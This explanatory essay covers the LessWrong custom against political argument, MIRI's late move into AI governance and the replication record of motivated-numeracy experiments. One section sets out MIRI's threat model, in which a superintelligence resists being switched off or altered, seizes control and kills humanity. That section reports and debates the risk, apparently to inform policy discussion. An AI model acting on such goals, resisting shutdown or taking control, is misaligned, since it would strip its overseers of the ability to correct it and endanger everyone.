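# The rationalist aversion to politics and the late entry into AI governance

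## Who the rationalists are and what AI governance means

The rationalist community is a loose network of people, centred on the online forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area, who try to reason more accurately. Many of them regard advanced artificial intelligence as a threat to human survival, and they were among the first to argue this, in the early 2000s. They took much longer to raise it with governments. The community's oldest AI organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked mainly on technical problems until 2023, when, as it reported the following year, it began moving to public communication and governance research. One common explanation for the delay is the "mind-killer norm", a LessWrong custom of avoiding arguments about party politics, named after a 2007 essay. Others attribute the delay to a deliberate strategy, and how much the custom mattered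 is still disputed.

### How the community formed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which is close to the opposite of its present aim. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that such a system would not automatically share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to what is now called *alignment*, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. MIRI took its current name in 2013. It has always been small, and spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

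The writing about rationality grew out of the AI work. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran a mailing list on future technology, and its members' poor reasoning exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence. He then worked directly on AI safety research, made less progress than he had hoped, and returned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He wanted to create a culture that would keep producing researchers. This plan needed talented recruits and some donors, and it could proceed for years without contact with government officials.

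In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the first content on LessWrong, a forum open to other writers. Traffic peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day. Then many of the core members stopped posting. Some were busy with the growing Bay Area community or with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops. Others left to write their own blogs, the best known of which became Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. "Rationalist" has since referred to a wider group than the forum's users.

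The community's 2023 survey received 558 responses. The median age was 29, about half of the respondents lived in the United States, and nearly nine in ten were male at birth. More than half of those who named a field worked or studied in computing. Nine people named law, and 24 worked for a government. Respondents were self-selected, so these proportions are rough, but they describe a group with far more programmers than civil servants.

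### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, whether by giving money or by choosing a career. It took shape in the same years and got its name in 2011. Its founders include the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It shares members, donors and worries with the rationalists, and outsiders often treat the two as one.

Rationalists and effective altruists overlapped heavily early on. In Hurford, Reese and colleagues' *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 255 of the 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists, or 31%, had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source. That share is probably too high, because the organisers advertised the survey on LessWrong and not on the websites of several large effective altruist groups. The respondents' priorities differed from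 MIRI's. When they ticked the causes they supported, 579 chose poverty, 332 chose risks from AI and 291 chose politics, although Hurford and colleagues remarked that politics got little attention in effective altruist circles. When LessWrong readers were asked in 2023 whether they were effective altruists, 28% of those who answered said yes, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no.

Effective altruist money also supported rationalist work. By July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the effective altruist world, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Effective altruist donors also funded much of the early research on AI governance, at bodies such as GovAI in Oxford and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. That research should be counted separately from what the rationalists themselves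 did about governments, and when they did it.

### The argument for extinction

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case that building it would probably kill everyone. MIRI argues that human ability is not a natural ceiling, and that AI that can improve AI may pass it quickly. A system that can finish long, difficult projects must keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles come up, and in that sense it has goals, whether or not it feels anything. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals, because they train a modern AI rather than design its inner workings, and training selects for behaviour they can observe. Natural selection similarly favoured reproduction but produced humans who crave sugar and invent junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach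 with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off or alters it. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore tend to take control away from people, and it would be able to. It would kill humans without malice, because it had other uses for the planet. Developers could not learn from the mistake, because the first failure of this kind would be final. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

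Many people who take the danger seriously give lower figures. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has at different times spoken of 10% within 20 years and of more than 50%. On LessWrong, the sharpest objections to the essay concerned speed. Critics argued that if AI systems about as capable as humans exist for several years before vastly stronger ones, people could use that time and those systems to work on the problem. One commenter thought that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay answered that slow progress doesn't remove the hard step, because whatever developers learn from systems too weak to take over must still hold for the first system that is strong enough. The critics agreed that this step exists but denied that developers would probably fail at it. One supported this by comparing AI to a machine built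 in America, which usually works in Australia too.

The disagreement matters for policy. Someone who expects a useful window can put most of their effort into technical research and hope to finish in time. MIRI now believes that this research has no hope of finishing in time and that only governments acting together can stop the companies.

### Governance, and four activities that get called politics

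*AI governance* means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI, and the research on them. Alignment researchers try to change the AI system, while people who work on governance try to change what developers may build, who checks their work, and what happens when they break a rule. The two sometimes overlap, as when an engineer does the technical work of designing a test for dangerous capabilities and a government makes the test compulsory.

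People often call all governance work "politics", and the word then covers activities that need different skills and carry different risks.

*Partisan politics* is competition between parties or political camps. It includes endorsing a candidate and arguing online about whether the left or the right has ruined the country. The mind-killer norm concerns this kind of politics.

*Policy research* means working out what a rule could contain and what it would do. A researcher can do this work for an entire career without meeting a politician. In 2025, for example, MIRI's technical governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

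*Lobbying* means asking lawmakers or officials for a particular decision, such as a vote for a bill or a change to one of its clauses. Much of it happens in private meetings, and people who know the procedure and the staff have an advantage. In the United States, lobbyists for a cause that isn't tied to either major party usually want allies in both.

*Public campaigning* means using books, advertisements, open letters or protests to try to change what citizens believe or demand. One example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025.

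US tax law makes some of the same distinctions. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the kind of charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, but it may lobby Congress as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does. Nonpartisan research and public education face no comparable limit, although the tax authority counts urging the public to contact legislators about a specific bill as lobbying.

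In practice the activities overlap. Someone who drafts a treaty as research begins lobbying when they ask a senator to sponsor it, and the senator belongs to a party. A custom against arguing over elections does not by itself stop anyone from drafting a treaty. People who have learned to distrust partisan argument might also find lobbying distasteful, and perhaps even policy research, but that claim needs its own evidence.

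### Training compute

Rules for AI need some way to identify the systems they apply to, and many proposals use *training compute*. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on numbers with decimal points. Each addition or multiplication of these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. Chip makers use a confusingly similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for a chip's speed in operations per second.

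For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years. A hundred thousand such chips would need under 12 days at constant full speed, which real chips don't sustain. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

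People who write rules like the measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because it depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover. *Frontier training* means training models at or beyond the capability of the strongest existing ones. What counts as frontier training therefore keeps changing, and a FLOP figure only approximates it.

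### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky publishes "Politics is the Mind-Killer" |
| Early 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2018 | GovAI begins work in Oxford |
| 2019 | CSET opens in Washington |
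| Late 2020 | MIRI starts to scale back its alignment research |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | *TIME* publishes Yudkowsky's call to shut down frontier training |
| May 2023 | Leading AI scientists sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 2023 | MIRI begins its move to communications and governance research |
| 2024 | MIRI launches its technical governance programme |
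| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears |

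## The 2007 advice against political argument and how LessWrong applied it

In February 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky published a short essay called *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on the blog Overcoming Bias. The title adapts a line about fear from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. The essay advised writers on how to choose examples, but within a few years LessWrong members were citing its title as a reason not to discuss politics at all. The essay, the forum's written rules and its members' habits differed in how much political discussion they discouraged, so anyone who blames "the norm" for the rationalists' late entry into AI governance has to specify which one they mean.

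### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky argues that among early humans, a political quarrel could decide who lived, who had allies and who got wealth or sex. In his view, people who argue about the minimum wage today are using instincts that evolved when the losing side might be killed. He cites no experiments for this and calls the reasons obvious, though psychologists have run many experiments on political reasoning.

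These instincts, in his account, turn arguments into soldiers. Someone who has picked a side feels bound to support every argument for it and to attack every argument that helps the opponents, and conceding a point feels like treason. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can lose the ability once an issue has a "Blue" and a "Green" position. (Blue and Green were chariot-racing factions in ancient Constantinople, and Yudkowsky uses them as stand-ins for modern parties.)

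Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI research. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A standard puzzle in the field asks students what a program should conclude about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, if it is told that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Any two conflicting rules would teach the same lesson. Yudkowsky complains that these two distract readers from the logic and may make Republican students feel unwelcome in AI. He suspects that whoever chose them couldn't resist a jab at Republicans.

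Yudkowsky recommends that writers making a point about science or reasoning take their examples from outside current politics. If the point is about politics itself, he suggests an old example, such as Louis XVI and the French Revolution. Writers who need to discuss a live dispute, such as an attempt to ban evolution from schools, should do so, he says, without blaming the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who see the culprits as a few rogues.

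He also says he does not want his readers to be apolitical, and he calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". He objects to learning or discussing rationality through politics, unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. The essay criticizes partisan politics, mostly gratuitous digs. It does not discuss government policy on AI or discourage anyone from drafting a law or talking to an official.

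### From advice to custom

LessWrong users vote on posts and comments, and the total, called karma, affects how many people see them. Members could therefore discourage a subject without a written rule by voting down posts and comments about it and replying with the slogan.

In January 2012, a user called thomblake argued in *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* that the custom had gone too far, beyond what the essay advised, and that a political post with a direct bearing on rationality should not lose points for its subject alone. One user replied that Yudkowsky had given personal advice and had never made it the blog's policy, but that the stricter custom that grew from it was a good one. The custom discouraged political remarks but did not ban them. Users penalized clumsy remarks more than careful ones and usually gave respected members more leeway.

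Users disagreed about whether political comments were downvoted for their subject or their quality. Another participant in the 2012 discussion claimed to downvote bad comments on any subject, and said political comments were usually bad. A member of a LessWrong group in Melbourne reported that talking politics at meetups had done more harm than good. But one user complained of losing points for any remark that someone might construe as political. Members split about 20 to 20 in a vote on whether to open a politics thread.

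In *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (January 2021), a LessWrong moderator attributed the drift to how people remember things. The moderator divided the essay into the slogan and three pieces of advice, and observed that most people had remembered only the slogan. Some had never read the essay and took its title to mean that politics was bad. A commenter added that when newcomers wanted to discuss politics but reasoned badly about it, quoting the slogan as a general rule was kinder than telling them so.

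### The written rules

LessWrong's moderators wrote the custom down when they relaunched the site in 2017. Their *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* listed "hot-button political issues" among things to keep to a minimum, and harassment and spam among things that were off limits. The moderators argued that political topics spread fast and crowd out others, and that they are often emotional, which makes it harder for people to agree or to practise their skills. They added that much of the discussion responds to news that nobody will care about in a few years, and that many people already discuss politics elsewhere, so a new contributor has little to add. They quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about politics as an important domain but left out its ending, which made an exception for people who are already rational.

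These guidelines applied only to the front page. Each member also had a personal blog on the site and could write about anything there, within the ordinary limits on conduct. The homepage hides personal posts by default, so their readers are mainly regular users who have changed their settings or who follow the writer. Moderators sometimes also hide the comments on such posts from the homepage's list of recent discussion. They have said they don't oppose political discussion as such and mainly want to keep it from being the first thing newcomers see.

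In January 2020, as a US presidential election approached, a moderator went further in a *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*. Posts about the election might not appear on the homepage or even on the page that lists all posts. The moderator conceded that the norm had become "a bit more expansive" than the essay, and gave three reasons for enforcing it. The first was that political examples make it harder for people to agree on the general point under discussion. The second was that politics gradually attracts the wrong members. For example, a forum might start with members who care only about rationality. People who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics join, and at first they talk about rationality too. If they begin to talk politics with one another, they attract people whose interests split 60 to 40, and eventually the forum has a different subject. The third reason was that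 people who dislike politics, or fear for their reputations, would leave.

The comments under the notice show how the moderators wanted members to write. One gave the example of a writer who notices that political factions often divide over facts more than over values. Instead of naming the factions, the writer could describe a quarrel between people who prefer strawberry ice cream and people who prefer vanilla, which turns out to be about whether vanilla causes cancer. Readers could then discuss the pattern without asking which side the forum was on.

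Some commenters doubted that there was a problem to solve. Two could not recall LessWrong ever being overrun by election talk. A moderator thought there had basically been a ban in 2016. Someone else remembered no ban, found election posts in the archive, and concluded that members had voluntarily followed an unwritten norm. The same commenter asked whether the moderators could make political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, since rationalists could not avoid politics forever. The commenter also regretted not having learned more about politics earlier.

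The moderators soon made a large exception to their rules. During the Covid pandemic they put the weekly updates of Zvi Mowshowitz, a popular rationalist blogger, on the front page. The updates were driven by the news and often openly political. In them, Mowshowitz attacked the mayor of New York and called for an end to the World Health Organization. A moderator admitted in the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* that the updates clearly broke the guidelines, but thought that many readers had no other good source of information in an emergency. The moderators also persuaded Mowshowitz to tone down the most partisan passages. A critic objected that the rules now applied to everyone except favoured members. The critic pointed out that AI safety was political too, and proposed admitting any topic with political implications while keeping out one-sided opinion pieces.

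The moderator Raemon (2021) collected 13 essays in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* for members to read before discussing politics on the site. The first is Yudkowsky's. Raemon advised new users who had come for a current political argument to spend time on other topics first, and said that moderators would not promote posts about the news. Moderators still disagreed about borderline cases. In one, a moderator took a political post off the front page after a colleague had put it there, and explained that others on the team now cared more about whether a post would stay relevant than whether it was political.

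### What the custom kept out

Under the written rules, most newcomers did not see posts about elections, candidates or the week's news. Members disapproved of a wider range of topics than the rules covered, though how much wider is hard to say. In the 2012 discussion, one user complained that a vocal part of the forum treated feminism, the purpose of juries, and the merits of democracy and authoritarianism as off limits. When the 2017 guidelines appeared, another user was more permissive, saying that economics and voting systems were useful subjects for rationalists and that only posts about race, gender or Donald Trump would need to be exceptional.

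Many political posts stayed up on LessWrong, and some scored well. LessWrong's list of later posts that link to *Politics is the Mind-Killer* includes one from 2012 on gun control, one from 2022 on the Russian invasion of Ukraine (174 points), and one from 2024 that makes a conservative case for alignment (208 points). Yudkowsky himself wrote about regulation in March 2007, a month after the essay.

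Even the strict view allowed discussion of AI law. The user who defended the custom in 2012 listed events that would justify talking about politics, and the first was a bill before the US Congress to regulate research on "friendly AI", an early name for what is now called alignment. This is evidence that rationalists did not consider AI legislation a forbidden subject. It also shows a passive attitude, because the forum responds only after Congress acts. *In Defense of Politics*, another LessWrong post, recommends the opposite order. It borrows from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that governments change course in a crisis and then adopt whatever ideas others have already developed. By that reasoning, people who wanted to influence AI law should have begun work well before any bill existed.

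LessWrong's rules therefore did not prevent work on AI governance. But people who spend years in a community that looks down on politics may still never learn how legislatures work or consider a career in government. A few members have described something like this. One wrote that the essay and the norm around it had shaped their thinking so much that they partly wished they had never read it. A defender of the slogan replied to a similar worry that it was never meant to keep rationalists with political talent out of politics. Both may be right, since a slogan can discourage people unintentionally. But nobody has counted the people who turned away from policy work for this reason, and those who wrote about their regrets are not a representative sample.

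### What "politics" meant

Much of the disagreement within LessWrong came from different understandings of the word "politics". One user had always taken it to mean loyalty to powerful camps, such as parties or nations, and thought that members discussed political principles all the time, usually politely. Another found this too narrow, because the forum's worst quarrels had been about feminism and men's "creepy" behaviour, which had little to do with who should be president. In this second view, the trouble starts when a belief on any subject becomes part of someone's identity.

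Yudkowsky gave his own answer in 2014, and Rob Bensinger, who later co-wrote MIRI's *The Problem*, recorded it in *Politics is hard mode*. Yudkowsky wrote that in many places he should have said "national politics as seen on TV", because he did not mean problems that a local group could fix. He was suspicious of people who put conventional national politics first, and he cited Robin Hanson's principle, "tug the rope sideways". Existing policy disputes resemble a tug-of-war, in which one more person pulling on either end changes little. Someone who pulls sideways, towards a change neither team has thought about, meets much less resistance.

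This principle favours work on neglected policies without a party line, so it doesn't support staying away from governments. AI safety was neglected and had no party line in 2014, and a rationalist who followed Hanson consistently could have gone to Washington that year to argue for it. The reasons MIRI and others gave for not doing so were mostly strategic and had little to do with the mind-killer norm.

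Other critics thought that the forum's own project made the taboo on politics incoherent, since members readily discussed ethics and machines that might take over the world. One critic pointed out that a friendly superintelligence would probably reduce the income and status of every politician in office. Yudkowsky had proposed that such a system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The same critic could not see how to do this without a way to weigh different people's values against each other, a problem that voting systems also have to solve.

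### Mind-killer or hard mode

Bensinger's post was the most careful attempt to change the slogan. He wanted people to say "politics is hard mode", after the difficult setting in a video game. Difficulty comes in degrees and depends on the person, whereas "mind-killer" suggests contamination. Telling someone they have been mind-killed also sounds like an insult, and people notice the fault in others much sooner than in themselves. Bensinger worried that the old phrase made rationalists and effective altruists look as if they would dismiss even a good political intervention. He said he wasn't trying to get people to talk about politics more.

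He also quoted a critic, Miri Mogilevsky, who thought better of the essay than of the people who cited it. She had seen commenters use the slogan to sneer at anyone who cared about politics. In the essay itself, she objected to the exception for groups in which everyone is rational. No such group exists, she argued, so people would have to think about politics alone, without the friends best able to correct them. Bensinger added that a ban on politics is hard to apply fairly, because people tend to see the status quo as neutral and call only the objections to it political.

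Scott Alexander, the Slate Star Codex blogger, defended the old phrase. He argued that "hard mode" sounds like a dare and that driving with your eyes closed is hard mode too. A driver who hits a tree at least learns from it, but someone who reasons badly about politics may never notice, convinced that everyone else is wrong. He also cited page views from his own blog, where his 2014 posts on politics had a median of somewhat over 3,000, his posts on race and gender about 8,000, and his most inflammatory political posts about 16,000, roughly five times the figure for posts on rationality. He expected LessWrong readers to have the same preferences and thought that relaxing the taboo would doom the forum. Page views measure what attracts readers, so they don't test the essay's claim that politics makes people reason worse.

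Bensinger replied that a community known for booing politics would drive away people with the connections and skills to handle a public controversy. Alexander thought Bensinger was confusing two groups. He did not think people who argue about abortion online were especially good at managing conflict, and he would look first for business managers, team captains and people with nonprofit experience. Both wanted to keep politics off the forum, and neither discussed legislative staff or policy analysts, the people an AI governance effort would have needed.

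In the 2012 discussion, one user raised an objection that bears more directly on lobbying, arguing that in a democracy it can be sensible to treat arguments as soldiers. The user's example was a society that throws heretics to the lions, where a crowd has begun to wonder whether some passing birds were a sign that Jupiter wants this to stop. Someone who cared only about truth would say that birds predict nothing, but someone who wanted to save the heretics would tell the crowd that eagles are known to bring urgent messages. Another user accepted that people who want to change society shouldn't antagonise their allies, but warned that a person may begin by defending an ally's false claim for tactical reasons and end by believing it. This user took "mind-killed" to mean exactly that, and the danger gives rationalists a reason to be wary of coalitions as well as television debates.

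### AI policy on the forum since 2025

In 2025 two members asked in a LessWrong post why the forum paid so little attention to AI governance and public outreach. One commenter rejected the premise and classified a sample of recent posts tagged "AI", finding that 34% were clearly about governance or relevant to it and another 12% might be. A second commenter, going by the titles in the same sample, counted only 12–15%. The first had included any post that mattered for AI policy, even if it was mainly about something else. Even by the lower count, the forum was clearly discussing governance. But the sample was taken two years after MIRI began its move into governance, so it cannot show how much the forum discussed the subject earlier, when the norm was supposedly harmful.

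Participants who agreed that there was a shortage gave different reasons for it. One thought that politics had been the mind-killer on the site in the past, but that this was no longer a good excuse. Another blamed the forum's taste for bluntness, which rewards people for saying true things at the wrong moment. Others did not mention the custom of avoiding politics. One suggested that the members best suited to governance work had already gone into it and gained nothing from posting. Several well-known AI policy writers published on Substack, and policy professionals might avoid LessWrong because hostile readers could use their comments against them.

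Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that LessWrong's AI safety community now concentrates heavily on governance, but that he thinks about politics in very different terms and could not make intellectual progress on the subject there. He compared this to the 2010s, when alignment researchers tried to persuade mainstream AI researchers. A mainstream researcher might admit that an AI could in principle improve itself, and then go back to work as if nothing had changed. Ngo thought LessWrong users would likewise concede that a heretical political belief might be true, and then not think through its implications. According to a reply to his later retrospective on alignment, Ngo believes one of the community's mistakes was giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform.

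The post that had prompted Ngo's complaint covered ethnonationalism, group differences in IQ, government debt and much else. Several commenters said this was why it was poorly received. Some found it full of hints that nobody could check, and others said his political posts contained plain errors. Ngo accepted that some of his political thinking was sloppy and said he was putting speed ahead of precision. When another participant was surprised to see politics on the site at all, a commenter replied that cheering for one American party against the other was still taboo, but that there had been no blanket ban on political subjects for years. The commenter said government decisions on AI were acceptable topics, as were campaigns over bills such as the one California's governor had vetoed.

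### The nonpartisan habit in effective altruism

Effective altruists developed a similar custom on their own forum. During a US presidential campaign, its moderators published a policy that kept posts for or against a candidate off the front page. Posts about policies closely tied to effective altruist causes, such as an AI bill, could still appear there. Users enforced the custom too. When one described ways to support Democrats in the 2020 election, others voted the post down almost to zero within 12 hours, and the writer withdrew it.

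In November 2024, EA Forum users argued over a moderator's decision to move a post about the American presidential election off the front page. The post compared the candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad, and told readers how to vote. It had 23 points after an hour, before the moderator moved it. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, the user who wrote it protested that no event that year would matter more to effective altruist causes than the election. The user's supporters pointed out that the moderators had left bitter personal disputes on the front page, though these were no easier to discuss calmly. Opponents replied that nearly all partisan posts would favour the same party, and that effective altruists would have to work with whoever won.

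The following August a user called LintzA published *Politics is an EA blindspot*, which argues that such restraint does more harm than people realise. Readers who never see prominent members discuss politics conclude that it can't matter much, and the movement's habit of deferring to senior people makes this worse. Funders pay for very little research that requires judgments about particular politicians, partly because tax law restricts what charities can do. Organisations that do analyse the political situation keep the results to themselves, so others can't build on them. LintzA's main example was the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid in 2025, which were perhaps the decade's biggest event in global health and surprised most of the community.

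LintzA's proposed remedy is for most effective altruists to stay nonpartisan while a few work openly inside each party, as other successful lobbies do. The movement has never avoided elections completely. The EA Forum's *Electoral politics* page lists posts on campaign donations from 2020 onwards and a well-received 2022 argument that effective altruists should not seek direct political power.

One commenter objected that LintzA had shown politics to be important but had not shown that it was neglected or that extra effort would achieve anything, which are the other two tests effective altruists apply to a cause. Another replied that those tests suit a new cause competing for money, while LintzA was asking people to be politically aware in the work they already did. The essay is based on its author's impressions, not on a survey or count. LintzA suspects that the mind-killer slogan had some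 influence on effective altruists, but mentions it last, after the fear of losing funders and access to officials, the dislike of adversarial argument, and the preference for neglected issues.

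## The evidence on whether political allegiance damages reasoning

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay depends on the claim that people reason worse about a question once it divides political camps. Experiments mostly support this, but they give much less support to the better-known claim that people who are good at reasoning are the most biased. Most of the research does not address whether a group thinks more clearly when it avoids political argument.

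### Motivated reasoning and prior beliefs

*Motivated reasoning* means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. They may immediately accept a study that supports that conclusion, search for flaws in one that contradicts it, or forget inconvenient facts. In politics, the motive might be party loyalty or fear of what friends would think.

It is hard to detect, because people who reason well from different starting points can also react differently to the same evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the correct change in belief:

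odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a source that is right two-thirds of the time reports that some claim about the economy is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or one half, so the report should halve anyone's odds that the claim is true. A Democrat who was 90% sure of the claim goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A Republican who gave it 20% goes from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Both have updated correctly and still disagree widely, but an onlooker might well accuse the Democrat of ignoring the evidence.

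Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the likelihood ratio. Someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it, and so trust the study less. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that a person who believes something out of wishful thinking responds to news much as a person with real evidence does.

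A reader who judges a study harshly may still take it into account. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking the habit to a disease. They rated the research more harshly than other readers did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

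One might expect skill with numbers to protect people from political bias. To test this, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study in the spring of 2013 and asked what the results meant. Some participants read about a new skin cream. A table reported how many patients' rashes had improved or worsened after two weeks, with and without it. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

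| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

The last column, which participants did not see, shows that patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 (74.8%) improved, compared with 107 of the 128 (83.6%) who did not use it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to read only the top row, where 223 patients got better and 75 got worse. The other is to read only the first column, where 223 patients improved with the cream and 107 improved without it.

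Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns counted cities where crime had risen or fallen. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. The gun table could therefore show that the ban reduced crime, which would suit most Democrats, or that it increased crime, which would suit most Republicans.

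Across all versions, 59% of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than chance. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among those who got at least seven questions right, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, with no meaningful difference by political outlook. Only 57% of participants with scores that high read the gun ban table correctly.

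Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more often partisans found the correct answer when it suited their side than when it suited their opponents. The gap was 25 percentage points for people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 for people with seven. This widening became known as "motivated numeracy". The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the estimate of this surprising effect was not very precise.

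Their explanation is that numerate people calculate only when they dislike the answer a glance suggests. A numerate Republican who glances at the table and concludes that the ban failed is happy with that answer and stops there. If the glance suggests that the ban worked, the same person does the division and discovers the mistake. A less numerate Republican would be just as glad to find the mistake but can't. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024), a philosophical analysis, argues that this mechanism gives people a motive to start reasoning but involves no motivated reasoning, since the numerate Republican's division is correct. But people who check only the results they dislike will still end up with a biased set of beliefs.

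Kahan and colleagues also explain the bias without relying on Yudkowsky's story about early humans. One citizen's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on crime, but a citizen whose opinion differs from their group's can lose friends or even work. So conforming is sensible for each person, though bad for the country. Very few factual questions carry this penalty; Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. By this account, AI regulation would become hard to reason about only once opinions on it signaled membership in a political camp.

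### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding about numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) cite one independent team in Australia that reproduced it, six papers that failed to, and three with mixed results. They put a replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) in the mixed group. It had 3,000 participants and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, Persson's team analysed the four versions of the table separately and found no general tendency for numeracy to change the effect of political ideology.

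The original researchers had responded to earlier failed replications by arguing that small samples of easily recruited volunteers did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a probability sample, which draws people at random from the whole population, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 people each saw the original numbers applied to one of five disputes: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more often right, by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was about 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, but this reversal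 of the original pattern was not statistically significant.

*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports a similar result from 2,799 participants and more gun-control data. People were right more often when the data suited their views. Numeracy made no difference to this bias, and training in statistics did not reduce it. McKenna and Dunning also examined the participants' reasons and found that the extra correct answers came from invalid arguments. This contradicts Kahan's account, in which people reach the welcome answer by doing the calculation.

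For *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (2022), Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues gave 1,015 adults in Sweden figures on refugees and crime. Participants who identified mainly with their nation and those with a global outlook misread the figures in opposite directions. Linköping University (2019) reported that people with greater analytical ability were less biased in this experiment, the reverse of Kahan's finding. Some heated topics produce no measurable bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 people interpreted data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on each.

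If Kahan had been right, numerate people, including LessWrong's many programmers, would have had a special reason to stay away from politics. The later studies largely remove that reason, although numerate people in the American probability sample as a whole were still about as biased as everyone else.

### Party loyalty or prior belief

Participants in the table experiments had to say what a study showed, so a wrong answer is a mistake whatever they believed beforehand. But prior belief can cause the mistake even without political loyalty. Someone who isn't sure how to read the table may fall back on what they already think about its subject, whether that is guns or skin cream.

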